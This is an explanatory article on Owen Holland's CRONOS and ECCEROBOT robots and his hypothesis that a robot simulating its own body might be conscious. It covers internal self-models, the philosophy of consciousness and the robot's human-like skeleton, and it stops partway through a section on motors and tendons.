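# Owen Holland's CRONOS and ECCEROBOT: could a robot that simulates itself become conscious?

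## What was Owen Holland trying to build, and why?

CRONOS and ECCEROBOT were two robotics projects that Owen Holland led between 2004 and 2011. Both built robots with bones, muscles and tendons modelled on the human body, unlike ordinary humanoids, which are conventional machines in a human shape. In both projects, the plan was to control the robot with the help of a computer simulation of its own body. With CRONOS, Holland also wanted to find out whether a robot that tries out its actions on an internal simulation of itself might be conscious, or might at least show some of the features that go with consciousness in people.

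The work belongs to machine consciousness, a field in which researchers model features of consciousness in machines or try to build a conscious machine. Holland's training suited the field. An old staff page from the University of the West of England, *Owen Holland*, describes a background in both psychology and engineering, and lists collective robotics (getting groups of simple robots to work together) and hand prostheses among his interests. He ran CRONOS from the University of Essex and later moved to the University of Sussex, where he is now an emeritus professor.

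### How machine consciousness became a field

In May 2001 about twenty psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers, neuroscientists and engineers met for three days at the Banbury Center on Long Island to discuss whether a machine can be conscious. The programme, the Swartz Foundation's *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), lists Holland as one of five organisers, alongside the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers. At the end Koch asked who would now answer yes, and all but one person raised a hand. Holland described the vote in his *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and took it as a sign that machine consciousness had become "a real possibility". There was no show of hands at the start, so it is not known whether the talks changed any minds.

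The vote also reflected less agreement than it appears to. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, who attended, recalled in *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* that the same problem came back at the end of each day. Whatever mechanism a speaker proposed as the basis of consciousness, the others could always imagine a computer running it without being conscious. Dietrich blamed human intuition, which he thought would find any physical explanation of consciousness unconvincing, and he still expected conscious computers to be possible. But the participants had voted that a conscious machine was possible without knowing how to build one.

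At Banbury, Holland and the Caltech engineer Rod Goodman proposed making a simple robot steadily more intelligent and watching its internal models for signs of consciousness. The abstract of their talk survives as Holland and Goodman's *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*. *Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2008), a review of the field by a member of Holland's team, lists later meetings in Skövde, Memphis, Birmingham, Turin and Antwerp, all by 2004. Funding was scarcer than meetings. *Models Consciousness* (Aleksander, 2004), a conference tutorial by Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London and another pioneer of the field, lists only a European call for proposals and Holland's grant under funding.

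### CRONOS, 2004 to 2007

That grant came from the Adventure Fund of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. The fund supported risky research, and only 13 of almost 700 applications succeeded. Industrial Robot's *Ground-breaking research to develop “conscious” robot* (2004) gives the sum as £493,290 for a three-year project at the universities of Essex and Bristol. Holland said there that the team hoped to learn what consciousness is by trying to build systems with "a form of artificial consciousness". He warned of a high risk of failure, but expected to learn something about human-like vision and building more intelligent robots even if the team produced no consciousness.

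Essex was to build the robot, and Bristol was to build the visual parts of its "brain". Tom Troscianko, an expert on the neuropsychology of primate vision, led the Bristol side and worked with Iain Gilchrist. At Essex, Rob Knight built the robot, also called CRONOS. *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008), a thesis from the project by Holland's doctoral student David Gamez, credits Holland, Knight and Richard Newcombe jointly with developing CRONOS and SIMNOS, the physics-based simulation of CRONOS that was to serve as its model of itself. Gamez built a simulated neural network to move SIMNOS's eye and worked out ways of predicting whether such a network is conscious. Another doctoral student, Hugo Marques, worked with Holland on robot imagination and continued after the grant ended.

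The plan was deliberately limited to one robot, with no language and no dealings with humans or other robots. In the abstract of a talk, CNRS's *Machine consciousness through internal modelling* (2005), Holland himself questioned whether a robot with no social life and no language could ever reach a consciousness that people would find intelligible.

Sources agree that CRONOS officially ended in 2007 but disagree about the month. A short web description, *CRONOS Project*, gives April, while Gamez's review gives July. Both dates are forecasts. July seems more likely, because Gamez was working on the project and the review went online in mid-June, after an April finish would have passed. Evans-Pughe (2009), in *I think, therefore…*, an article for the magazine *Engineering and Technology*, also gives 2007 as the official end, though Holland told her that the team needed about another year before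 they could let the whole system run and watch what it did.

### ECCEROBOT, 2009 to 2011

ECCEROBOT stands for Embodied Cognition in a Compliantly Engineered Robot. Compliance is the springiness that lets a joint or limb give way under force, as a human arm does when someone pushes it. The project ran from 1 January 2009 to 31 December 2011 under the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme. A copy of the EU's project data, *ECCEROBOT*, lists a total cost of €2,999,276, of which the EU's share was €2,334,875. Evans-Pughe gives the EU grant as €3m, which is closer to the total cost. Holland coordinated the work from Sussex. ETF Robotics' *ECCEROBOT* and Evans-Pughe list his partners as the Technical University of Munich, the University of Zurich, the electrical engineering faculty in Belgrade and The Robot Studio, the company Knight had set up in France.

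The official aims no longer included consciousness. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists three goals in *Anthropomimetic robot with the inner human body structure and mechanisms*: to build a robot that copies the inner mechanics of the human body, to work out how it moves and how to control it, and to use its human-like build to produce "some human-like cognitive features". The description does not use the word "consciousness". Evans-Pughe reports that the team would reuse the simulation strategy from CRONOS but concentrate on predicting and controlling movement, and that Holland meant to return to machine consciousness afterwards with better modelling tools.

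### Experience and the functions that go with it

If you touch a hot pan, you snatch your hand away, say "ow", and use a cloth next time. An engineer could build a robot that does all three. But you also feel pain, which is an example of phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. There is something it is like to be you at that moment. Whether the robot experiences anything is a separate question from whether it pulls its hand back.

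Chalmers called the two halves of this puzzle the "easy" and "hard" problems. The easy problem is to explain functions such as telling things apart, directing attention and reporting one's own internal states. This is difficult, but researchers have some idea how to do it. The hard problem is to explain why these functions come with any experience.

People do a good deal without much conscious involvement. Gamez gives the example in his review of a driver who gets home from work while thinking about other things. He also quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of a patient who froze in mid-sentence during an epileptic seizure, then picked up a cup, drank from it and walked to the door, with a blank face and no answer to anything Damasio said. So a person can carry out purposeful-looking actions, apparently without being conscious. Gamez adds that such actions tend to be stereotyped,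 and suggests that people can hold a conversation or learn many new behaviours only while conscious.

Even a conscious experience depends on processing that the person isn't aware of. The neuroscientist Geraint Rees gave Evans-Pughe the example of tasting wine. Receptors on the tongue respond differently to a fine Bordeaux and a cheap Chardonnay, the brain does some computation, and the taster thinks "Ooh that's nice!" The taster can't become aware of the computation, however hard they concentrate.

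Humans do many things and carry out a lot of complicated mental processing without conscious experience, so neither a robot's behavior nor the complexity of its processing is enough to show that it is conscious.

### Internal models

An internal model is a structure inside an agent that stands for something else, and that the agent can run to predict how that thing will behave. For example, before lifting a sofa to carry it upstairs, you might picture the turn at the landing, realize the sofa will jam there, and decide to stand it on end. A photograph of the staircase also stands for the staircase, but you can't run it to predict what will happen to the sofa.

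That plan uses two models. Your world model, the internal model of your surroundings, includes the stairs, the landing and the sofa. Your self-model, the internal model of your own body and abilities, includes how far you can reach, how much you can lift and whether your back can take the strain. Neither is much use alone. Even with a perfect model of the staircase, you couldn't work out whether you can get the sofa up it without a model of yourself, so the self-model has to act inside the world model.

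A forward model has the narrower job of predicting the results of a motor command. You notice your own when its prediction is wrong. If you pick up an empty milk carton that you believe is full, your hand flies upward because you set the effort for a heavier carton. The same problem is acute for a robot with springy limbs. Gamez explains in the thesis that CRONOS's arm follows a different path and stops in a different place when it carries a different load, so its controller has to predict the effect of the load and cancel it in advance.

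Holland's design used SIMNOS as the self-model and a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings as the world model. CRONOS would try out possible actions with SIMNOS, then carry out the one it selected.

### Craik, Metzinger and Damasio

Holland drew all of these ideas from others, taking the idea of the model from a psychologist and looking to a philosopher and a neurologist for reasons to connect it with consciousness.

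Kenneth Craik was a Cambridge psychologist who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking works by modelling. An organism that carries in its head "a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions" can try out alternatives there, pick the best one and react to events before they happen. The model must work like the thing it represents in the respects that matter, but it need not look like it. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. Holland quotes the "small-scale model" passage at the start of *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007), and adds his own proposal that the best way to represent possible actions may be to let a model of the agent interact with a model of reality. Craik's passage is about behaving intelligently, and he does not claim in it that running the model would feel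 like anything.

Holland drew on the work of Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who argues in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody has a self, if a self means an inner thing that does the experiencing. According to Metzinger, the brain instead builds and updates a self-model, which people do not recognise as a model. He calls a representation transparent when its owner takes it for the real thing in this way, much as someone watching a bird through a clean window sees the bird and not the glass. In 2001 Holland and Goodman had speculated that a robot's self-model would turn out to be "a conscious entity". By 2007 Holland was making the more modest claim that the self-model might be transparent in Metzinger's sense, and so might offer "a useful analogue of a conscious entity".

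Damasio, the neurologist with the epileptic patient, argues in *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999) that the brain keeps a running map of the body's condition, from blood chemistry and the state of the heart and gut to the position of the limbs. He calls this map the proto-self and does not consider it conscious. In his account, the simplest form of consciousness begins when the brain also registers how an object, such as a cup on the table, is changing the state of the body on that map. This idea could appeal to someone whose robot would carry a detailed model of its own skeleton and muscles. But it fits CRONOS only partly, because much of Damasio's map concerns keeping an organism alive, and CRONOS had limbs to map but no blood chemistry to regulate.

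### Four kinds of machine consciousness

People who say they work on machine consciousness can mean very different things by it, and Gamez's review sorts the work into four categories:

- MC1 covers machines with the external behaviour that people associate with consciousness. How the machine produces the behaviour does not matter, and a gigantic lookup table would do.
- MC2 covers machines with cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness, such as imagination, emotion, or internal models of the body and its environment.
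- MC3 covers machines with an architecture that someone claims is a cause or correlate of human consciousness. One example is the global workspace, the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that many processes in the brain compete to broadcast their information to all the others.
- MC4 covers machines that are phenomenally conscious.

The first three categories deal with Chalmers's easy problem, and Gamez regards them as fairly uncontroversial. Only MC4 requires that the machine experience anything. One system can belong to several categories, but success in one does not guarantee success in the next. Gamez points out that a program simulating fear may contain no fear, just as a program modeling the price of gold contains no gold.

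Gamez places CRONOS in MC2, MC3 and MC4. He says that Holland's approach treats internal models as a large part of how people think while conscious (MC2), and also as something that might produce human consciousness or at least accompany it. He labels the second claim MC4, though by his own definitions it reads more like MC3. He also warns elsewhere in the review that simulating a "conscious" architecture may not be enough to make a machine conscious.

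## Why might a robot that simulates itself become conscious?

Holland's argument begins with a practical problem: how can a robot choose sensible actions in a world that keeps surprising it? It ends with the suggestion that the robot's model of itself might be conscious. The fullest version is in Holland's *Computation, cognition, and control*, the slides of a conference talk he gave in 2004, the year the CRONOS grant began. He did not number his steps, but with one addition from a chapter he published in 2007 they run roughly as follows:

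1. An agent has a mission to carry out in a world that changes and is sometimes new to it.
2. Fixed reactions and memories of past cases will not cover everything the agent meets.
3. So the agent must predict the results of actions it has never tried.
4. A good way to predict them is to simulate them.
5. The agent's body stays much the same while its surroundings change, so it should keep its self-model separate from its world model.
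6. The self-model deals only with the world model, and takes it for the real world.
7. A self-model in this position resembles the transparent self-model that, according to Metzinger, people take to be themselves.
8. So the self-model may be what is conscious.

Steps 1 to 5 are about acting well, so you could accept all of them and still believe that the robot feels nothing. Experience first enters the argument at step 6, with the words "takes it for the real world", and the argument is much weaker from there on.

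### Why simulate at all?

Holland starts by arguing that all brains have the same overall job, which is to spread copies of their owners' genes, because natural selection kept the genes for brains that produced behaviour leading to reproduction. He doesn't think brains do this job perfectly. The tree kangaroo, for example, lives in trees, although its family's powerful back legs and balancing tail are well adapted to flat plains. He also asked his audience to consider whether they had come to the conference because it was the best available way to pass on their genes. This evolutionary argument matters more for animals than for CRONOS, because a robot's builders can decide what its mission is.

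The agent has to carry out its mission in a world that Holland calls "complex, occasionally novel, dynamic, and hostile". He says that a designer couldn't program in a response to every situation, and that the agent couldn't learn the result of every action in every situation. He offers no experiment here, but if some situations are new, nobody can have listed them in advance and the agent can't remember them.

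This is a good argument against a list of cases but a weaker one against fixed reactions, because a rule such as "turn away from anything close" works in rooms the designer never saw. Holland therefore also needs evidence that simple rules fail too often in a complicated world.

His alternative is an agent that has learned enough to predict what its actions will do, including actions it has never tried. Suppose a robot has pushed boxes and picked up balls, but has never had to fetch a ball from behind a heavy box. If it knows how its arm moves and how boxes slide, it can work out that pushing the box will trap the ball against the wall, while reaching over the top will not. Holland again supports this with an argument rather than an experiment, and his answer to whether prediction would let an agent succeed is "Maybe".

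Holland allows that an agent might predict results directly, "somehow", rather than indirectly through simulation. An experienced driver may see at once that a gap is too narrow, without picturing the car scraping through it. So in the fourth step, Holland argues that simulation is a good way to predict results, but does not show that it is the only way or the best.

Holland has some evidence that people use simulation. He cites the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow, who proposed in 2002 that the brain can activate the areas that prepare a movement without making the movement, and can produce perceptual activity without input from the senses. Hesslow also proposed that the brain can link the two, so that imagining an action calls up roughly what the person would have seen or felt if they had acted. This supports the idea that human brains simulate, but it doesn't show whether simulation is worth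 building into a robot.

In Holland's account, a simulation only predicts what will probably happen if the agent takes an action. If the predicted result is exactly the goal, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise it has to judge how much the result would help, store that judgement, and compare it with others, all of which takes time and energy. Holland argues that the agent does not need to find the perfect action. It only has to do better than it would without simulating, even after accounting for the time and energy that simulation uses. He says an agent that can do this will beat a purely reactive one, which is true almost by definition, but building a robot that meets the condition is hard.

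### Why keep the body and the world apart?

An agent can affect the world only through its body, and in Holland's account the world can affect the agent's mission only by affecting that body. So the agent has to simulate the features of its body and the world that matter to how they interact. A robot reaching over a box needs to simulate the length of its arm and the height of the box, but probably not the colour of either.

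This is more than control engineers usually include in an internal model. In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) contrasts their standard approach, which models the machine and some outside disturbances, with giving a robot an internal simulator of both itself and its environment.

Holland prefers separate models of the agent's body and the world to one combined model because the body and the world behave so differently. The body is always present, changes slowly, and usually moves because the agent told it to. The surroundings can change completely when the agent goes through a door, and may contain unfamiliar objects in unexpected places. With a separate self-model, the agent can keep what it knows about its body when it enters the next room and replace only the model of the room. Video-game designers similarly build a character once and use it in many levels.

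Holland finds support in an argument about people by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and the science writer Sandra Blakeslee. You know without trying that you can't lift a truck, so they argue that your brain must represent both you and the truck, and that the two representations must interact. They also describe a patient born without arms who had apparently normal phantom arms from an early age. Holland takes this as a sign that parts of the body model may be innate.

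The phantom arms are good evidence that the brain's model of the body is more than a record of the limbs that are there. But they don't show that the brain separates its self-model from its world model as neatly as a programmer would. The separation is a sensible design choice for a robot, and Holland supports it with an argument and some suggestive human cases.

### Does a robot need internal models?

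The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected the demand for internal models. In 1990 he wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. Hoffmann (2022), in *Body schema or the body as its own best model*, quotes that line and Brooks's 1991 claim that in very simple intelligence explicit models of the world "simply get in the way". For example, if someone keeps moving the chairs in a room, a cleaning robot with a map has to keep correcting the map, while one that just turns whenever it bumps into something can carry on cleaning.

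Holland knew this kind of robotics well. He took up behaviour-based robotics, the approach Brooks championed, in 1988 and won a British government award for the work in 1990, according to the biography attached to the abstract of his NASA talk, *Could We Build a Conscious Robot?* (Holland, 2006).

Holland also gave his 2004 audience a good example of how a few reflexes can accomplish a task that seems to need a map and a plan. Some robots have to gather many small scattered objects into a single pile. Each robot turns away from walls and other robots, reverses and turns if it is pushing more than three objects, and otherwise drives straight ahead. Holland asked what extra cognitive abilities the robots would need, then proposed running them as they were. A robot that pushes its load into a pile will back off and leave the load there, so piles can grow without any robot keeping track of where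 they are.

Even judgements about one's own body may need only a simple controller. Holland described simulated agents that could tell whether they would fit through an opening, or catch an object they could no longer see. Researchers had used artificial evolution to produce the agents' controllers, which were simple neural networks containing nothing like SIMNOS.

Holland sides with the philosophers Andy Clark and Rick Grush, who call an agent "cognitive" only if it can use a model in place of acting directly on the world. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for all skilled control of behaviour, including the control of a well-timed movement. Holland says that people control their higher-level behaviour with internal models, and that purely reactive mechanisms cannot achieve the same results.

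Part of this reply is true only by definition. If cognition means using models, then cognition needs models, and Brooks could answer that his robots manage well without cognition. The important claim is the factual one, that reactive systems can't produce some kinds of behaviour. It is easiest to defend for choices between things that haven't happened yet. Brooks advises sensing the world well and often, but a robot at the top of a staircase can't sense the result of driving off until it has driven off.

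Hoffmann extends Brooks's objection from the world to the body. Holland had given the body's constant presence as a reason for the agent to have a separate, stable model of it. Hoffmann draws nearly the opposite conclusion from that presence, that the agent may be able to use its body directly without modeling it at all.

Hoffmann's best example is the octopus, a highly intelligent animal with eight arms that can bend almost anywhere. Researchers have found no map of the body in its central nervous system. Yoram Yekutieli and colleagues suggest that the octopus reaches by making a bend in the arm, pointing the base at the target and sending the bend along the arm until the suckers touch something. An octopus that reaches this way doesn't need to know how long its arm is. Hoffmann also mentions walking machines that go down a ramp without motors, sensors or a controller, and a dead trout that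 swims upstream in the right currents.

The trout and the walking machine show that the body itself can produce much of a movement, but neither is choosing between plans, and Holland's argument is mainly about deciding which movement to make. The octopus is a harder case for him, because it is clever but seems to manage without a central body map. People fall somewhere in between. Human brains contain several maps of the body, but Hoffmann describes them as largely implicit and spread out, and says that people rely partly on the body and the nerves outside the brain. Nerve signals are too slow for people to guide fast movements by feedback alone, which is one reason to predict.

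Hoffmann recommends using the body directly wherever possible, but he accepts that a solution that depends on one particular body may not work in another body or another place. He also accepts that, without a model, engineers find it harder to understand a robot or guarantee what it will do. He adds that springy, complicated bodies are notoriously hard to model, and CRONOS had that sort of body.

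More recent mathematics supports Holland's general point. *What Capable Agents Must Know*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presents theorems that build on 2025 work by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. They imply that an agent which performs well across a suitable range of uncertain tasks must contain some structure that predicts its world, even if it can observe only part of that world. But the agent needs only the predictive structure that its tasks test for, and a neural network could have this structure scattered through it without containing a simulated body.

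The case for some kind of internal prediction is strong, at least for agents that have to handle many new situations, but the case for an explicit self-model like SIMNOS, which an engineer can switch on and watch, is weaker. Holland needs an explicit self-model for the rest of his argument because he wants to say that this part of the robot might be conscious.

### From a useful model to a conscious one

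When SIMNOS reaches for a cup, the cup is simulated, as is everything else the self-model touches. Holland, Knight and Newcombe gave this great weight in their 2007 chapter, *The Role of the Self Process in Embodied Machine Consciousness*. In *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (2008), a collective review of the book containing the chapter, Aleksander, Awret and colleagues summarise the chapter as claiming that the agent's representation of itself interacts with its representation of the environment, is conscious of it, and "takes [it] to be the real thing".

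The self-model is built so that it interacts only with simulated objects. The claim that it takes them to be real could mean two very different things. It could mean that nothing in the self-model marks a cup as simulated, so the simulated hand closes on it as the real hand would close on a real cup. This is easy to arrange, and it is equally true of a video-game character that walks into a wall. The claim could also mean that the cup seems real to the self-model, as the cup on your desk seems real to you. In that case, the self-model already has a point of view, and there is something it is like to be that self-model.

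The engineering supports only the first meaning, but a conclusion about consciousness needs the second. The argument moves from useful function to experience at this step.

Metzinger's theory is supposed to make that step easier. Holland quotes Metzinger's description of the self we experience as "a virtual agent perceiving virtual objects in a virtual world", which is very close to a description of SIMNOS. Holland made the same comparison in a short public talk from around 2012. According to a reader's comment on Conscious Entities' *Building Consciousness* (2017), a blog post about the talk, he told the audience that "your real self is just as fake as your imagined self", since both are models.

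The resemblance is real but structural, and it supports the case for a conscious robot only if one accepts Metzinger's theory of people. Even then it may not be enough, because transparency is one of eleven constraints that Metzinger places on conscious representations, and a robot could meet it and fail most of the others.

Evans-Pughe's description of the idea behind CRONOS has a similar gap. She writes that, according to Metzinger, Damasio and others, an intelligent agent needs an interacting self-model and world model to be conscious. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that a robot with both models would be conscious. For CRONOS to become conscious, the two models would have to be enough, perhaps together with other things the robot already had.

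In 2004, Holland proposed that in humans, and perhaps in other animals, the internal model of the agent is conscious and the agent itself is not. He had been reading the biologist Richard Dawkins, who suggested in 1976 that consciousness might arise when the brain's simulation of the world becomes so complete that it has to include a model of itself. Holland suggested a small change, that the simulation has to include a model of the whole machine. Planning how to carry a sofa, for example, requires a model of your arms and back more than a model of your neurons.

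Holland then used the hypothesis to explain several features of consciousness. An agent has to keep both models up to date even when it isn't planning, or they will be wrong when it needs them. On Holland's account, you are conscious of the effects of these updates on your self-model, and of the effects of the self-model's own activity. This would explain why you can be fully conscious on a train with nothing to decide. If only the result of a computation reaches the self-model, the account would also fit Rees's wine taster, who notices the pleasant taste but has no access to the computation behind it.

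The self-model doesn't control the body, either. When you reach for a cup, another part of the brain sends the command. The self-model receives information that the arm has moved and, in Holland's account, attributes the movement to itself. Other parts of the agent also run the self-model through possible actions and use the results.

All of this is conjecture, and Holland called it a hypothesis. It is quite an attractive account of what people are conscious of and why they feel in charge. But it doesn't explain why updating the self-model should feel like anything, when updating a satnav presumably doesn't. The usefulness of self-models can't explain this by itself. In the NASA abstract, Holland asked whether a conscious autonomous robot would have any real advantage over a merely autonomous one. If it wouldn't, the robot could get all the benefits of simulation without being conscious.

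If Holland's hypothesis were correct, building the robot would also raise an ethical problem. Holland announced his grant in his slides and, a few slides later, ended with Metzinger's warning that suffering begins with conscious self-models, and that serious academic research should therefore ban attempts to create them artificially.

### A conscious entity or a useful analogue?

Holland sometimes made a weaker claim than he did in 2004. His argument can be read strongly, as saying that the self-model is conscious, or cautiously, as saying only that it resembles a conscious entity closely enough to be worth studying. Engineers can learn how a wing behaves from a wind-tunnel model that never flies. In the same way, researchers might learn from SIMNOS how a transparent self-model works even if SIMNOS had no subjective experience.

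The 2001 talk was on the strong side, and it reached the conclusion by a different argument. Holland and Goodman observed that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the intelligent ones. They thought, by analogy with engineering, that the most intelligent controllers must be ones that build models, adapt them and use them to predict. So something in the structure of such controllers might make consciousness possible. They guessed that the key stage would come when the robot's single world model split into two linked models, one of the world and one of the robot.

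This argument rests on a correlation between intelligence and consciousness. Intelligent animals also tend to have large brains and long childhoods, and any of these traits might be what matters for consciousness. Holland later put less weight on the link. In a 2017 reply to the Conscious Entities post, he wrote that he didn't think intelligence and consciousness had much in common beyond their dependence on modelling.

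In *Robots with internal models* (2003), the engineers Holland and Goodman said plainly that they would like to build a conscious machine. They declined to define consciousness, following the biologist Francis Crick's advice that an early definition would probably mislead. They were more confident that consciousness had something to do with the operation of a sophisticated control system, and noted that they knew more about control systems than most philosophers did. This is a reasonable way to start a research programme, but without a definition it is hard to tell when the programme has succeeded. The paper also reported experiments with a simple simulated robot, which Gamez notes Holland and Goodman did not claim was conscious.

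Holland's later claims varied in strength. The 2006 NASA abstract said only that the self-model "may well support some consciousness-related phenomena", which could include functions such as attention as well as experience. The 2007 chapter with Knight and Newcombe returned to the strong reading. As Aleksander and colleagues report it, the chapter held that consciousness is simply an emergent property of an agent's representations of itself. It did not claim that CRONOS and SIMNOS were already conscious, but suggested that a more complete version might be. The reviewers thought that this would encourage people who already believed in machine consciousness and leave sceptics unconvinced.

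Yet in *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, published the same year, Holland offered only the "useful analogue". Holland (2008) was similarly careful in *Control and Consciousness in the Animal and the Machine*. He drew parallels with "some aspects" of Metzinger's theory and presented self-models as a possible link between control and consciousness.

The cautious reading is much easier to defend, because it would still hold if SIMNOS felt nothing, provided that SIMNOS shared the relevant structure with a human self-model. Confirming it would also achieve less, because a successful analogue could teach researchers about consciousness without being an example of it.

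Holland's basic idea about consciousness stayed fairly constant. A Conscious Entities post described his view as being that consciousness is all about an internal model of the world, and objected that people also picture themselves picturing themselves. Holland replied that his basic idea had been very close to Metzinger's, and that what mattered for consciousness was "the situation of the self model" among the agent's other models. His reply corrects the post's description of his view, but doesn't explain how a robot with a model of its body would come to have a model of its own modelling.

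Both readings depend on the self-model being like a human one. Holland, Knight and Newcombe argued that people would recognise a robot as conscious only if its consciousness was sufficiently like their own, and that the robot would need a body like theirs to have such a consciousness.

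## Why did the robot need a human-like body, and how was CRONOS built?

Holland wanted the robot's body to resemble a person's partly so people could recognise any consciousness it had. He also thought its self-model could resemble a person's only if its body did. In *The Anthropomimetic Principle*, Holland and Knight (2006) asked what kind of body might let a robot form a self-model that could support consciousness. They chose a human-like one "for want of any better information", since human consciousness is the only kind people know about reliably.

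This is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know what causes consciousness. If you had one working radio and no idea how it worked, the safest way to build another would be to copy every part, though you would probably copy some that don't matter, such as the case. But Holland and Knight couldn't copy every part of a person, so they had to guess which ones mattered.

### Would people recognise a consciousness unlike their own?

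The argument from recognition is about whether people could detect consciousness in a robot. A six-legged robot that finds its way by sonar might be conscious without anyone being able to tell. Still, a research team learns little from a success it can't detect, which is a good practical reason to give the robot a familiar body.

It's less clear that a human-like body makes consciousness easier to detect. As Evans-Pughe notes, we find out that other people are conscious by asking them about their internal states. CRONOS had no language, so nobody could test it this way.

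A human-like body can also mislead people. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) separates anthropomorphism, people's tendency to attribute human qualities to non-human things, from anthropomimesis, the practice of building human-like features into a machine. Designers who copy people well may encourage others to see a mind that isn't there. Holland himself recalled being surprised by CRONOS's "immediate emotional and intellectual impact" in a passage quoted in the Science Museum Group's *CRONOS/ECCE1, the first anthropomimetic robot*. The way Knight built the robot produced this effect, whether or not it was conscious.

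### Does a human-like self-model need a human-like body?

In his NASA abstract, Holland said he hoped the robot would acquire a self-model similar to ours. He believed this required a skeleton, muscles, tendons and human-like eyes, so that the robot would have to control itself in roughly the way a person does.

This argument is good if the robot learns its self-model by moving. A factory arm with a motor in each joint could learn how far each joint turns, but not how a shoulder shifts when the hand takes a heavy bag, because its own shoulder doesn't shift much.

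The argument is weaker for CRONOS because engineers wrote SIMNOS and could have simulated a human body without building one, although they would then have had no real body to test the predictions on. The phantom arms of the patient born without arms also weaken the argument. If parts of the human body model are innate, as Holland suspected, a human-like self-model doesn't always need a matching body.

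It is also unclear how closely the robot's body must match a human's. According to Aleksander and colleagues, the 2007 chapter by Holland, Knight and Newcombe required the robot to have a body like a human's "at some level of abstraction". That could include a wheeled robot with a camera and an arm if the level is abstract enough, or only humans if it is detailed enough.

Holland's team copied bones, muscles and tendons, but other writers emphasize different aspects of the body. *Conscious machines*, a review essay, argues that a machine could have experiences only if it had "a richly affective musculature" and a nervous system, and ties this to the idea of a living body that produces and maintains itself. An electric motor pulling on a cord would not meet that standard. Globeistan's *The synthetic self*, an essay about giving robots a sense of self, bases the human self on the distinction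 between what is part of one's body and what isn't. It concludes that an AI with no body could never have a sense of self like ours. This is a reason to give a robot a body, but not specifically a human-like one, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has a boundary between itself and its surroundings.

Holland's earlier argument for internal models required a body whose actions were worth predicting, but not a human-like one. Holland and Goodman had planned to start with a simple robot, and the hypothetical agent in Holland's later case for separate body and world models could be a submarine. Such an agent needs a human-like body only if the aim is a human-like consciousness.

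Gamez gives another reason for building a springy body. Controlling one requires forward models, and some researchers have proposed that using forward models is one of the key factors behind consciousness. This connects the body directly to Holland's argument about prediction, but the same reasoning would apply to a springy body that wasn't human-like.

### The anthropomimetic principle

Holland and Knight used the word "anthropomimetic" for a robot that copies the human body's inner structure and workings as well as its shape. The structure and workings matter because they both enable and limit human perception and action. Holland and Knight counted about 70 major humanoid projects around the world in 2006, and found that most of these robots resembled humans only in shape. There were good reasons for this, such as NASA's need for robots to repair spacecraft designed for human workers, for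 which a human shape was enough.

An ordinary humanoid usually has a motor at each joint. The motors are stiff: they hold their position when pushed, so the robot can put its hand exactly where its controller specifies. But because the motors don't give way, an unexpected collision can damage the gears or injure a person.

In *ECCE1*, a paper about a reworked version of CRONOS, Marques, Jäntsch and colleagues use Honda's ASIMO as their example of a conventional humanoid. ASIMO keeps its torso straight and stiff as it walks, and it recovers from a push with precise, stiff corrections. A walking person's torso swings, and their body absorbs much of a push by bending.

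They identify four features of the human body that designers of conventional humanoids usually ignore:

- Muscles pull on tendons, and there are more muscles than there are independent joint movements.
- Some muscles cross several joints. The biceps, for example, bends the elbow and also affects the shoulder.
- Muscles and tendons are springy.
- Some joints, such as the shoulder complex, have no fixed axis of rotation.

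Each feature makes a robot harder to control, and Holland and Knight did not expect copying the body to produce a better machine in every respect. Their trial knee had two metal balls that rested in moulded cups when the leg was straight and rolled as it bent. They accepted that it might be inferior to an engineered hinge in many ways, but thought it better represented the control problem that a brain has to solve.

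### Bones and joints

According to ECCEROBOT's project site, CRONOS stands for "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System". British sellers write "or near offer" in small ads when they will accept a little less than the asking price.

Holland said his part was to have the idea, find the money and ask Knight whether he could build such a robot. According to the Science Museum Group's *Prototype of the CRONOS/ECCE1 robot*, the pair studied anatomy textbooks and made a trial model from scrap wood, wire and elastic. They then built a life-size copy of the human skeleton, with unpowered elastic in place of muscles, before working out how to power it.

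The bones had to anchor tendons as well as hold joints apart, and where a tendon attaches determines how much leverage the muscle has as the joint moves. This required irregular shapes, and machining dozens of them would have been slow and expensive, so the builders used Polymorph, a plastic that softens in hot water at about 60°C. They could shape it by hand until it cooled to about 30°C, and reheat it to correct mistakes. To make a ball-and-socket joint, they moulded the plastic around a metal ball on a rod. The plastic shrank slightly as it cooled, which kept the joint tight. The Science Museum's catalogue lists "3D printed plastics" among the robot's materials. This is probably a mistake, because Holland and Knight describe moulding by hand and the catalogue itself calls the skeleton "hand-crafted".

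CRONOS had a torso, head and arms, but no legs. Its neck had four long vertebrae where a person has seven short ones, partly because there was no room for the motors and tendons that a faithful copy would need. The long neck also made up for a clumsy hand. CRONOS couldn't turn a cup in its fingers to see the other side, as a person can, so Holland and Knight gave it a neck that could crane around the cup.

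The first shoulder was close enough to a human one to dislocate in the same way, although it had no shoulder blade. Holland and Knight decided that this design was unnecessarily complicated and made the second prototype's shoulder simpler and less human-like. The new arm was better in almost every respect, but it couldn't move as far up and down, so they planned to bring back some of the original features.

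### Motors and tendons

A muscle can only pull, so most joints have muscles that work against each other. Your biceps bends your elbow and your triceps straightens it. If both pull at once, the elbow settles where their forces balance the load.

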